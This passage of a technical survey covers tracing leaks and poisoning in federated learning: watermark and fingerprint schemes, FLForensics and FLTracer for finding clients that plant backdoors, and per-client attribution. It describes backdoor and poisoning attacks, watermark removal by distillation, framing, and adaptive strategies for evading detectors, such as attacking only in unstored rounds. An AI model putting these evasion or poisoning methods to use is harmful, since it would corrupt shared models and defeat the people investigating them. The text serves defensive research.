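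An honest station may also fail the complete check, which requires a valid proof and a mark with all 128 bits correct. At 95% accuracy per bit, about six bits will be wrong. Karim and colleagues calculate that a 202-bit mark could tolerate up to 15 errors and that honest stations would then pass at least 95% of the time.

The proof doesn't help identify a leaker either, since guilty and innocent stations all hold valid credentials. To identify the leaker, the investigator needs the client fingerprint, which indicates who received the copy. Even then, an intruder may have stolen the copy from the station, or the server may have leaked its own version.

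### What the bound assumes

The fingerprints are Tardos codes like BlackCATT's, but with only two symbols, 0 and 1. Each position has its own secret probability p of being 1, and a station's complete list of bits is its code row. The investigator scores every row against the bits recovered from the suspect model, using the same rule as BlackCATT.

The limit on false accusations depends mainly on the assumption that an innocent station's row is independent of the recovered bits. The probabilities would be the same if the server had drawn that row after the investigator read the suspect model. Under this assumption, the limit holds however the guilty stations mixed or damaged their copies, because it is conditional on the recovered bits.

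The assumption fails if a thief obtains the server's code table and writes an innocent station's row into a model. It may also fail if attackers can repeatedly submit altered models and see whom the system accuses. The calculation can't detect either problem, so the server has to keep the table secret and control how investigators use it.

ZK-Trace adds the fingerprints only after training, so clients' updates can't spread them to other copies as they can in BlackCATT. But under ordinary FedAvg, each station also receives the global model during training, before the model has a client fingerprint. A station could sell the copy from the last round, which contains everyone's identity marks and nothing that singles out the seller. The ZK-Trace tests cover only the fingerprinted copies.

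### Two thresholds

Suppose there are N = 10 stations, n = 512 bits, and a budget of ε = 0.001, the highest acceptable probability that an investigation names any innocent station. Dividing the budget among the ten stations gives each 0.01%.

Karim and colleagues begin with a candidate threshold:

Z = √(2nL), with L = ln(N/ε)

L is ln(10,000), or 9.21, so Z is √(2 × 512 × 9.21) = 97.1. An innocent station's score averages zero and typically lies within about 22.6 points (the square root of 512) of zero. A score of 97.1 would be extremely unlikely if innocent scores followed a bell curve, but they may not, because the probabilities p can be as low as 1/600 and a chance match on such a rare bit adds 24.5 points.

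A higher threshold allows for the worst case:

Z(certified) = BL/3 + √((BL/3)² + 2nL)

where B is the largest number of points that one bit can add. With B = 24.5, this gives 75.1 + √(75.1² + 9,431), or about 198. A station with a higher score can be named within the budget whatever bits the investigator recovered, as long as the independence assumption holds.

### Why a score of 120 needs its own certificate

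Between 97 and 198, the risk depends on the recovered bits. Suppose for simplicity that p is 0.1 at all 512 positions. If the suspect model's bits are all 1s, an innocent station gains 3 points for each of its ones and loses 0.33 for each zero, so a modest number of chance matches can produce a high score. If the model's bits are all 0s, the station gains 0.33 for each zero and loses 3 for each one, so its score can't rise as quickly by chance. The mean and variance are the same in both cases, but high scores are more likely when the bits are all 1s.

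ZK-Trace therefore calculates a separate limit for each suspect model:

chance that any innocent score exceeds z ≤ N · e^(−αz) · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₙ

For each bit, M is the average of e^(α × points) for an innocent station, given the recovered bit and its probability p. The formula is valid for any positive α, so the software searches for one that makes the limit small. In the simplified example, the limit for a score of 97.1 is about 0.01% if the model has only zeros and about 0.34% if it has only ones, which exceeds the budget of 0.1%.

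If the limit is within the budget, the calculation is a certificate for the accusation. The software rounds in the cautious direction so a rounding error can't produce a false certificate. A station whose score exceeds the candidate threshold but that has no certificate is only a lead for further investigation.

A judge who has the recovered bits, the probabilities and the stations' rows can repeat the calculation without the suspect's cooperation. The server commits to each row when a station enrols, so it can't later substitute a row that fits the suspect model better.

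### Single copies and mixtures

The main test used 16 trained federations, six with navigation data and ten with CIFAR-10, each with ten stations. For each federation, Karim and colleagues tested all ten fingerprinted copies and all 45 averages of two copies. They reserved half the budget for detecting deliberately reversed fingerprints, which raised the candidate threshold to about 101.

| Data | Single copies traced | Two-client mixtures traced | Innocent stations named |
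|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation signals | 60 of 60 | 270 of 270 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 of 100 | 442 of 450 | 0 |
| Total | 160 of 160 | 712 of 720 | 0 |

The false-accusation limit met the budget for all 880 models. Since 880 tests are too few to establish a rate below 0.1%, the guarantee depends on the mathematics and the independence assumption.

Larger groups often escaped detection. In separate tests without certificates, a threshold of 97.1 detected 65% of three-station groups on navigation data and 50% on CIFAR-10, but only 10% and 5% of five-station groups.

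These results are for fingerprints in the batch-normalisation weights. ZK-Trace can also put a longer fingerprint in the network's features, the internal numbers it calculates from an input before producing an output. The server selects 2,048 test inputs and trains each copy so that, for each input, the sign of a certain combination of features encodes one bit of the fingerprint.

The feature mark caught every sampled group of up to five stations. It caught all groups of eight on CIFAR-10 and 76% of them on navigation data. It lowered the copies' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on navigation data and 6.1 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 4.5 points for the weight mark.

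The group's own model keeps its accuracy, but the stations have to use the marked copies. The accuracy figures come from tests with five classes. In tests with all six types of interference, the marked copies' recognition rate was on average 10.9 percentage points lower, and up to 18 points lower for the harder types. Operators would have to weigh that loss against the value of tracing a leak.

### Distillation

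A thief can also train a new network to imitate the stolen one (distillation). The new network has its own weights, so marks in the old weights usually disappear. ZK-Trace's weight mark did not survive in any of the 20 runs, and FedTracker's tracing became no better than chance.

Whether the feature mark survives depends on what the new network copies:

| Method | Runs in which the feature mark survived |
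|---|---|
| Imitating the features with the same type of network | 20 of 20 |
| Imitating the features with a larger network | 19 of 20 |
| Imitating only the answers | 0 of 20 |
| Rotating the features without changing the answers | 0 of 20 |

Marks that survive feature imitation offer limited protection, because a thief can choose the method, and one who knows about the mark would imitate only the model's answers. A mark that survives in one setting may also fail in another. DUW's marks survived feature imitation in all ten runs on CIFAR-10 but in only three of ten on navigation data, which could be chance.

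Copies stolen through distillation are somewhat less accurate than the originals. In the weight-mark tests, the copies reached about 80% accuracy on both datasets, compared with 93% for the original navigation model and 85% for the original CIFAR-10 model.

A station that has worked out its own fingerprint can attack it more directly. Reversing every bit doesn't work well, because a strongly negative score is also suspicious. Karim and colleagues tried reversing the weight mark and replacing the feature mark with random bits. With the least training, 5 of 20 copies escaped detection, and with twice as much, all 20 did. With four times as much, none escaped, because the weight score had become too negative. The station can't see its score, so it would have to guess when to stop.

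### Stations with different data

Identity marks worked poorly when the stations had very different data. As Karim and colleagues distributed the classes more unevenly, the share of stations they could identify on navigation data fell from 98% with moderate differences to 79% with larger ones and 16% in the most extreme case. On CIFAR-10, it was still 51% in the most extreme case.

Each training exercise needs examples from five classes, so a station without them can't train and never adds its mark. Every station that trained was identifiable, but in six of the ten most extreme navigation runs, no station trained. Client fingerprints don't have this problem because the server writes them itself.

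Karim and colleagues simulated all ten stations by dividing recordings from one measurement campaign. Real stations have different antennas and surroundings, and the team imitated some of these differences by changing the signal strength and noise. Tracing succeeded in all 100 trials, but exact identification, which means naming the leaker and no innocent station, fell towards chance. They don't report how many innocent stations the system named in these trials. Until someone tests the system at separate sites, the error-free results in the main experiment are weak evidence of how it would perform with real stations.

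### Framing

An attacker can't frame an innocent station for a leak by copying its public mark, because accusations rely on the secret fingerprint. In ten such attempts, ZK-Trace never accused the victim. It also accused no innocent station in 400 trials in which colluders adjusted the recovered bits. However, the colluders adjusted the bits towards their own majority rather than towards a chosen victim, so these trials don't measure resistance to deliberate framing.

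The accuser may be dishonest too. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied accusers who claim that an independently trained model is a copy of theirs. Such an accuser looks for slightly altered images that many models misclassify in the same way, and registers them as a secret test. A model that someone else trains later then appears to contain the accuser's mark. The attack worked against every scheme the researchers tested and against Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

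A timestamp doesn't prevent this, because the accuser prepares the images before the other model exists. The timestamp proves how old the evidence is, but not that it is specific to one model. Similarly, ZK-Trace's commitments prevent the server from changing a station's row later, but a judge also needs to know that the server honestly generated the codes and the method of reading them.

As with FedTracker and TraMark, a dishonest server could also leak station 4's copy and blame the station, or write station 4's row into another model. The scores and certificates would look the same as if the station had leaked its copy. A signed delivery receipt would show that station 4 received the copy, but not that the server kept its own version safe. Karim and colleagues therefore assume that the server is honest.

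In the 1990s, cryptographers proposed asymmetric fingerprinting as a remedy for digital goods. The seller and the buyer create the marked copy together, and only the buyer sees the result. If the seller later finds that copy elsewhere, the seller can prove that it didn't come from the seller's own files. Using this in ZK-Trace would require the server to train each station's copy without seeing it, which the present design doesn't allow.

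### Splitting the key among the clients

Another way to reduce the need to trust the server is to divide the key to a watermark among the clients. In the method from *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026), a chosen minimum number of clients must cooperate to check the mark. If five hospitals set that minimum at three, for example, any three of them could check it, but no fewer.

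The key is a long list of random numbers, one for each model parameter. Shamir secret sharing splits each number into shares. Suppose one number in the key is 7 and any two of three hospitals should be able to use it. A trusted dealer draws a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the hospitals its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine the line and therefore the 7, while one point is compatible with any number. To require all three hospitals, the dealer uses a parabola. The real method uses wrap-around whole numbers, as secure aggregation does, and the clients can create the shares without a dealer.

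To embed the mark, each hospital multiplies its share by a public constant, in this case 3, −3 or 1. The results, 30, −39 and 16, add up to 7. Each hospital adds a scaled-down version of its result to its model before secure aggregation. The server sees only the combined model, which has moved slightly in the direction of the key.

To check a suspect model, each cooperating hospital multiplies the model's parameters by its shares of the key and adds up the products. Combining these totals shows how closely the model matches the key, without anyone reconstructing the key. Bakr and colleagues accept a match if its score is at least four standard deviations above the average for unmarked models. They estimate that an unmarked model would pass about 0.003% of the time. This estimate relies on a bell curve fitted to 10,000 comparisons per dataset, too few to confirm such a small rate directly.

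The shared mark remained detectable with 128 clients, whereas separate marks for each client became too weak at 16. It lowered accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points or less in tests with 32 clients. It also survived the removal of 90% of the parameters. Fine-tuning with up to 20% of the training data could remove it only by substantially lowering accuracy.

Distillation did remove it, but the thief needed about 20% or more of the training data to produce a good model. One of 128 clients would have difficulty getting that much, but a member of a five-hospital group may already have it. The method also requires access to the suspect model's parameters and assumes that all clients follow the rules during training.

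Threshold watermarking lets a group prove that it owns a model without trusting the server or any single member with the key. It can't identify a leaker, because every client receives the same mark. For that, the group would still need client fingerprints and a server it trusts to embed them.

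## Finding the clients behind a poisoned model: FLForensics

Marks in the clients' copies can show who leaked a model, but not who corrupted it. Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics to identify the clients who planted a backdoor that the server's defences missed during training. Suppose a group of hospitals has trained a model to read scans, and a doctor notices that it has labelled an obvious tumour "healthy". The scan has a small white square in one corner, which triggers the backdoor. FLForensics uses this one misread scan and the updates that the server has stored to trace the backdoor to the clients responsible.

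### Why defences during training miss attackers

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a typical defence. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous behaviour and flags clients whose real updates keep differing from the prediction. The idea is that an honest client runs the same program on the same data every round, while an attacker makes up its numbers. The supporting theorem assumes IID data. In the method's own tests, with 28% malicious clients, detection became less accurate when there were more attackers or the clients' data differed more.

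Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector on non-IID data with 20% malicious clients. They used three attacks:

- **Scaling.** Malicious clients train on mislabelled examples with a trigger, as described earlier, but here they didn't multiply their updates, which made them harder to detect.
- **ALIE** (short for "a little is enough"). Malicious clients use the same examples but calculate updates that resemble honest ones.
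- **Edge.** Malicious clients mislabel unusual examples without adding a trigger. In one test, they labelled unripe bananas as cucumbers.

The table shows the share of honest clients that FLDetector flagged, followed by the share of malicious clients that it missed.

| Dataset | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 54% / 85% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 56% / 80% |
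| MNIST (digits) | 4% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 98% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (fruit) | 44% / 88% | 91% / 100% | 28% / 25% |

On three datasets, FLDetector misclassified every client under the ALIE attack. This suggests that the malicious updates were more predictable than the honest ones. Jia and colleagues also point out that FLDetector can't detect clients that poison only their data, because these clients follow the training program and their updates are as consistent as those of honest clients.

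Other defences change how the server combines the updates. For each parameter, the Median rule takes the middle of the clients' values, and the Trim rule discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. These rules reduced the scaling attack's success rate from 95% to about 1% on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they raised it from 68% under FedAvg to 93% with Median and 95% with Trim. When clients have different data, extreme values may come from honest clients with rare examples, so discarding those values can increase the attackers' influence.

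Most detectors also treat whatever most clients do as normal, so, as *FedUP* (2025) notes, they stop working when most clients are malicious.

Some defences do much better in particular settings. With FLTrust, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), where ten clients fine-tuned a model, FLTrust kept the attacks' success rate near zero until all ten clients were malicious. It never excluded a client completely, but it gave malicious clients less influence, with average trust scores of 0.16 to 0.29 compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for honest ones. But when Jia and colleagues used FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the scaling attack still succeeded 64% of the time. A server's operator can't know in advance whether a defence will work, so they need a way to investigate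 after it fails.

### From one wrong answer to a score for every client

FLForensics measures the mistake with ℓ, the cross-entropy loss for the attacker's chosen label (−ln of its probability, as in BlackCATT). The loss is 2.30 if the untrained model gives the marked scan a 10% probability of being healthy, and 0.11 if the finished model gives it 90%. In this example, training lowers the loss by about 2.2, and the investigator wants to know which clients caused the drop.

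Let wₜ be the global model at the start of round t. The gradient Gₜ is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. For a small change to the model, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives

ℓ(wₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(wₜ) + Gₜ · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Adding up this approximation over all R rounds gives the total fall in the loss:

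ℓ(start) − ℓ(end) ≈ −[ G₁·(w₂ − w₁) + G₂·(w₃ − w₂) + … + G_R·(w_R₊₁ − w_R) ]

Each change in the global model comes from many clients. To score client i, FLForensics replaces that change with the one that the client's update Δᵢₜ would have caused alone. The client's influence score is

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ · (Gₜ · Δᵢₜ)

where αₜ is the step size by which the server multiplies the combined update. The sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part. A positive score means that the client pushed the model towards the wrong answer. In ordinary FedAvg with equal weights, each client's real effect is smaller by a factor equal to the number of clients, but this doesn't change their ranking.

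In the experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescaled every update to a length of one. The score then depends on the direction of a client's updates rather than their size, so one very large update can't dominate it. But the scores no longer measure how much of the fall in the loss each client caused.

### Honest clients with many examples of the target label

Honest clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen label also get high scores, like the clients with many cat photographs in the earlier example. Suppose hospital A planted the backdoor and hospital B is an honest screening clinic where nearly all scans are healthy. Both push the model towards calling the marked scan "healthy", so both score highly.

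FLForensics adds a second score, s′, for an input without the trigger. The server can generate an image of random noise, label it "healthy", and repeat the calculation with the gradient for that image. B also pushes the model towards "healthy" for this image, so its second score is high too. A has mainly taught the model to react to the white square, so its second score is low. Honest hospitals with few healthy scans have low scores for both inputs.

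A real healthy scan can replace the noise. Jia and colleagues tried both and found similar results in most cases, though real inputs sometimes led to slightly fewer false accusations.

### Clustering and the ratio threshold

With two scores for each client, the server can plot every client as a point. It then looks for attackers in four steps:

1. It divides each score by the difference between the highest and lowest values of that score, so that neither dominates the distances between points.
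2. It groups nearby points with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance. Points far from any group become outliers.
3. It keeps the groups whose average s is positive, because their members pushed the model towards the wrong answer.
4. For each remaining group, it divides the total s′ by the total s. It accuses every group whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups together.

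In a small example, the model has two parameters and the server has stored one round, with a step size of 1. The gradient is (1, −2) for the marked scan and (1, 0.5) for the noise image. Hospital A sends the update (−0.5, 0.3), so its scores are

s = −[1 × (−0.5) + (−2) × 0.3] = 1.1

s′ = −[1 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.3] = 0.35

The same calculation gives the other hospitals' scores. To keep the numbers simple, the example skips the rescaling and treats each hospital as its own group.

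| Hospital | Update | s | s′ | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the attacker | (−0.5, 0.3) | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| B, honest, many healthy scans | (−0.8, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| C, honest, few healthy scans | (0.2, −0.1) | −0.4 | −0.15 | Not used |

FLForensics excludes C because its s is negative. The pooled ratio for A and B is (0.35 + 0.85)/(1.1 + 0.6) = 0.71. A's ratio is below this threshold and B's is above it, so FLForensics flags only A as malicious.

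The published rule for outliers needs an extra check that s is positive. Without it, the server accuses any outlier whose own ratio is at or below the threshold. If C were an outlier, its ratio would be −0.15/−0.4 = 0.38, and the server would accuse it even though it had pushed the model away from the wrong answer.

A more basic problem is that the threshold is relative. The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. If only one group remains, its ratio equals the threshold. The method will therefore flag some clients as malicious even when the model has made an ordinary mistake.

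Jia and colleagues suggest that the server treat the error as ordinary and accuse nobody if the ratio of every remaining group is between 0.2 and 5. The invented example would count as ordinary under this test, but real attackers' ratios must usually be more extreme, because the test correctly classified 96% of 50 inputs from an attack. It also correctly classified 98% of 50 ordinary errors. However, a model with 83% accuracy makes 1,700 errors in 10,000 answers, and if 2% of them were classified as attacks, the server would open 34 mistaken investigations.

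### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues prove that attackers and honest clients with many examples of the target label score at least as high on s as other honest clients. They also prove that the difference s′ − s is no larger for an attacker than for any honest client. When both clients' s scores are positive, the same holds for the ratio s′/s. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

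- In every stored round, an attacker's update alone would leave the loss for the marked input no higher than an honest client's update would, and the loss for the unmarked input no lower.
- The loss changes along a straight line near the current model, so the first-order approximation is exact.
- Honest clients with more examples of the target label push the marked input further towards that label than other honest clients do.
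- Every client takes part in every stored round, and the unmarked input is a real example with the target label.

The proofs are short because the assumptions contain most of the result. If the loss is linear, each client's score is the sum of the drops in loss that its updates would have caused alone. The first assumption is that these drops are at least as large for attackers as for honest clients in every round, so attackers' scores must also be at least as large.

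The theorems don't guarantee that the scores are far enough apart for the clustering to separate the clients, or limit the false accusation rate. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice. Their experiments also depart from the theory by using random noise as the unmarked input and rescaling the updates. The main evidence for the method is therefore its test results.

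### Test results

The experiments combined the three attacks with the five datasets. Four datasets had 100 clients each, 20 of them malicious, and ImageNet-Fruits had 40, eight of them malicious. All clients trained in every round, for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and the server stored every tenth round. For each dataset, the investigation started from one randomly chosen input that the poisoned model had misclassified.

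FLForensics identified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. The others were:

| Dataset and attack | Honest clients accused | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140, scaling | 2 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Sentiment140, edge | 3 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| ImageNet-Fruits, edge | 1 of 32 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, edge | 0 of 80 | 2 of 20 |

Over all 15 combinations, FLForensics missed about 1% of the malicious clients and accused 6 of 1,056 honest ones, or 0.6%. This is a large improvement on FLDetector, but 0.6% is still more than 50 times the 0.01% needed for a group of 100 clients. Clients in the same run are clustered together, so their errors aren't independent and the true rate is uncertain.

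The second score made a clear difference. A version of FLForensics that used only s accused 10% to 16% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 combinations. Jia and colleagues also adapted two methods for finding individual poisoned training examples and gave them access to the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, these methods accused 10% to 23% of the honest clients.

Further tests used CIFAR-10 and the scaling attack. With 40% malicious clients, FLForensics missed 5% of the malicious clients and accused no honest ones. When the clients' data differed more from one another than in the main tests, it missed 15% and again accused no honest clients.

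The method also worked when the server used Median, Trim or FLTrust. It did worse with FLAME, another defence that filters suspicious updates. FLAME cut the edge attack's success rate to 9%, and FLForensics then found all the attackers but wrongly flagged eight of the 80 honest clients.

FLForensics doesn't work for attacks that make a model worse at everything, because there is no difference between a marked and an unmarked input. Jia and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

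### Storing the updates

The server needs each client's updates, so it can't use ordinary secure aggregation. Storing 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took 15.2 gigabytes for the CIFAR-10 model. Storage grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so 50 rounds would take about 5 gigabytes. FLForensics still made no errors with 50 stored rounds. With ten, it accused three honest clients.

These models were small. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing 150 full updates from each of 100 clients would take about 210 terabytes. Groups whose clients train only small additional modules would need much less storage.

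*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) stores less for a related purpose. Several servers jointly train a model on data that none of them can read, and later compare a misclassified input with each owner's training examples. They save only the gradients for the model's final layer and compress them with random projections, which replace a long list of numbers with a much shorter list of random combinations of them. This roughly preserves the similarities that the method measures. FLForensics also compares lists of numbers, so the same approach might work there, but this is untested.

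UTrace also shows why it is useful to score clients without first removing their data. An older method removes one data owner's influence from the model and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. If two owners added the same poisoned examples, removing either owner's influence may leave the backdoor in place, so both look innocent. Gradient-based scores avoid this problem because they count each owner's contribution even if another owner made the same one.

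Many developers don't keep gradients, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) give in *Beware What You Autocomplete* as a reason why methods like FLForensics don't suit large models that write code. Their system, CodeTracer, uses a language model to describe the flaw in generated code and then searches the training data for examples with the same flaw. A server in federated learning has no training data to search. It could ask clients to search their own, but a guilty client could delete the evidence first unless it had to keep a dataset that matched a hash recorded earlier.

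Storing updates also creates a privacy risk. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody breaks into the server, but acknowledge that an intruder who did so after training would find information the server would otherwise have deleted. A group therefore has to decide how long to keep the updates. If it deletes them after a year, it can't use them to investigate a backdoor discovered later.

### Attackers who adapt

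An attacker who knows about FLForensics can poison fewer rounds or use a weaker trigger. Jia and colleagues tried several such changes to the scaling attack on CIFAR-10:

| Change to the attack | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack with a 50% chance in each round | 55% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Attack with a 20% chance in each round | 20% | 35% | 1.3% |
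| Attack only in every tenth round | 12% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Put the trigger in random places | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Use a trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

The FLForensics paper concludes that whatever helps attackers escape also weakens their attack. This is true of the changes it tested, but a 20% success rate could still be dangerous in a model used to read scans. The attacker in the test with that success rate would have kept seven of its 20 clients in the group.

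Weak attacks are also risky for honest clients. In the last row of the table, FLForensics flagged ten honest clients and no attackers. The 100 clients formed ten groups that each specialised in one class, so the ten flagged clients were probably those with the most examples of the target label. An investigator should check how often the trigger works before accusing anyone.

Jia and colleagues don't report a test in which the attacker avoids the stored rounds. If the server stores updates from every tenth round and an attacker learns the schedule, the malicious clients can behave honestly in those rounds and attack in the other nine. The stored updates would contain little direct evidence of the attack. The server would prevent this by choosing the rounds at random after the clients have sent their updates.

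Attackers could also exploit the relative threshold. Suppose 20 malicious clients have scores of 1.1 and 0.35, like hospital A. Ten others work with them but also train on many real healthy scans, which gives them scores of 1.7 and 1.2. Ten honest clients have hospital B's scores of 0.6 and 0.85. The pooled ratio is 0.61. The first 20 attackers fall below it, but the other ten have a ratio of 0.71 and escape detection. None of the published tests covers this strategy.

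Recent work on a different kind of score suggests that such manipulation is realistic. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied systems that reward clients for improving the model. One client added a few artificial training examples, mostly for labels it lacked, and adjusted them in each round so that their effect on the model matched the direction and size of the model's recent changes. Its measured contribution rose substantially and most honest clients' shares fell, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. The study didn't test FLForensics, which measures influence on one answer rather than general usefulness, but both kinds of score depend on numbers that clients can influence through their training.

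### FLTracer: tracing an attack while it happens

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines updates as they arrive instead of waiting for the model to give a wrong answer. The server discards suspicious updates and records when an attack began, what kind it was and which part of the model it changed. The method also works for attacks that make the model worse at everything.

FLTracer compares four features of the clients' updates, each of which points to a different kind of attack:

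| Feature | Attack that it indicates | Attack type traced correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the numbers | Reversing the signs of an update | 84% |
| Rank of each number among the clients' values | Altering values while imitating honest updates | 78% |
| Final layer, which chooses the label | Training on wrong labels | 95% |
| Earlier layers, which detect shapes and other features | Planting a backdoor | 80% |

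For the first three features, the server reduces each client's values to one number and measures its distance from the median. It flags a client if this distance is more than 2.5 times the typical spread. On a bell curve, 99.38% of values lie below 2.5, so this figure describes how rarely an honest client would score above that value. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a flagged client is malicious, but that probability also depends on how many attackers there are.

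Backdoors require a longer check, because honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers. The server first compares the clients in the current round and selects those whose earlier layers look unusual. It then compares each selected client with its own past behaviour, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting a changing quantity from noisy earlier measurements. A children's hospital may look unusual in the same way every round, while a client that suddenly starts training on images with a trigger departs from its own pattern.

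This approach relies on an honest client's data staying the same or changing slowly. Zhang and colleagues tested gradual change with driving images, adding dusk and then night pictures to the original daytime ones. FLTracer still blocked the backdoor. But if a hospital replaced all its scanners at once, the server might discard the hospital's updates. Zhang and colleagues accept losing such clients in order to keep poisoned data out.

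An attacker that poisons its updates from the first round never establishes an honest pattern, so FLTracer has to compare clients with one another. In a test of this strategy, the backdoor worked only 14% of the time, partly because a backdoor is hard to plant before the model has learned its main task. An attacker that knew all the honest updates and altered only the layers least likely to attract attention reached a success rate of 27% after 100 rounds.

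In the main tests with non-IID data, FLTracer made fewer errors than three other defences. The table shows averages for backdoor attacks on four datasets.

| Defence | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLTracer | 99.1% | 2.3% |
| DnC | 85.9% | 18.3% |
| MKrum | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| FLAME | 47.7% | 29.3% |

When each client had examples of only one class, FLTracer's detection rate fell to 94% and it flagged 7.7% of honest updates. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also identifies mistakenly flagging honest clients as a common problem for detectors in complex settings.

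These false-positive rates apply to each round, so they are more useful for filtering updates than for accusing clients. FLTracer lets a wrongly flagged client take part again later, and losing one update does little harm. But if each client took part in 20 rounds, and a 2.3% error rate applied independently each time, a consortium that expelled members after one flag would lose about 37% of its honest members. Repeated flags would be stronger evidence, unless the errors repeatedly affect the same unusual clients.

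A newer detector, described in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), also uses each client's history. The server calculates 22 structural features of each update and six measures of how the client's behaviour drifts over time. It adds only low-risk updates to its record of normal behaviour, and none from suspicious rounds. This should make it harder for an attacker to change gradually until poisoned updates look normal. The server doesn't need a clean dataset, but it must see individual updates.

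### False reports

FLForensics depends on someone honestly reporting a misclassified input, while FLTracer needs no report. Jia and colleagues leave open how their method would perform if someone deliberately designed the reported input. A rival trying to frame the screening clinic could look for an image that the model misclassifies as "healthy" and on which the clinic has an unusually strong influence. The server's scores would then be correct for that image but misleading about who poisoned the model.

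Gao, Quan and colleagues also assume that users report errors honestly. So do Rose and colleagues, but they warn that a malicious user could flood the system with reports or try to incriminate a particular data owner. They suggest adding cryptographic commitments, which would let an investigator check that the model received the reported input and gave the reported answer. This would expose an invented report, but not a real query that the user designed to frame someone. An investigator can reduce that risk by collecting several misclassified inputs from different users and checking whether they all lead to the same clients.

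## Finding the clients behind a single answer: TraceFL and ProToken

FLForensics traces attacks, so it starts from an answer already flagged as suspicious. A consortium may also want to know which clients shaped an ordinary answer. If the model correctly recognises mucus in an image of colon tissue, the consortium may want to reward the hospital whose data made this possible. If the model is wrong, the consortium may want to know whose data to check first, without assuming bad faith.

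*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) ranks clients by how much each contributed to a single classification. *ProToken* (MLSys 2026) extends the idea to generated text. Both rely on FedAvg combining the clients' models by simple averaging.

### Dividing one neuron's output

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. FedAvg averages the clients' weights, so the neuron's sum in the global model is a weighted average of the sums that the clients' own neurons would give for the same inputs:

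w·z = p₁(w₁·z) + p₂(w₂·z) + … + p_K(w_K·z)

Here z is the list of the neuron's inputs, w its weights in the global model, wₖ its weights in client k's model, and pₖ that client's share of the training examples. Suppose hospital A has 3,000 scans and hospital B has 1,000, and the neuron receives the inputs 2 and 1.

| | Weights | Sum | Share of the data | Part of the global sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
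| Hospital A | 1.0 and −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Hospital B | −0.8 and 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Global model | 0.55 and −0.2 | 0.9 | | 0.9 |

A raised the neuron's sum by 1.2 and B lowered it by 0.3. The server can calculate this without seeing any scans.

### Where the division stops being exact

The hospitals' weighted values add up to the global neuron's value only before the activation function. ReLU leaves the global neuron's 0.9 unchanged, but if the server applied ReLU to each hospital's neuron separately, B's −1.2 would become zero and the weighted total would be 1.2.

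Both systems therefore divide sums rather than the outputs of activation functions. They also take each layer's inputs from the global model instead of running each client's model from start to finish. This keeps the division exact within a layer, but the inputs to later layers already combine contributions from all clients. If an early layer learned to find the edges of a tumour from B's data, A may still get most of the credit for a later neuron that uses those edges. Adding up the parts from many layers therefore gives a useful score, but it doesn't divide the final answer exactly.

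Training over many rounds adds another problem, because every client starts each round from the same global model. Suppose the neuron's sum was 0.8 before the round, and then A raised it by 0.8 in its own copy while B lowered it by 2.0 in its own. After weighting, the new sum of 0.9 consists of 0.8 from earlier rounds, 0.6 from A's training and −0.5 from B's. The simple division credits A with 1.2, but A received half of that from the server. A hospital that helped to build up the 0.8 but did not take part in this round gets no credit.

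The division also needs a plain weighted average. A server that uses the Median rule has no fixed weights by which to divide the result. Small modules added to language models can cause trouble too, because many consist of two tables of numbers that the model multiplies together, and averaging each table separately doesn't generally give the average of the products. If one client's tables contain 2 and 1 and another's contain 0 and 3, the products are 2 and 0, which average 1. Averaging each table separately gives 1 and 2, whose product is 2.

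### From neurons to a ranking

A large network has many neurons that are irrelevant to a particular answer. TraceFL runs the input through the global model and calculates a gradient for each active neuron, which measures how much the score for the predicted label would change if the neuron's output changed slightly. It then multiplies each client's part of the neuron's sum by this gradient and adds up the results:

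Tₖ = Σ βⱼ · cⱼ · pₖ · (wₖⱼ·zⱼ)

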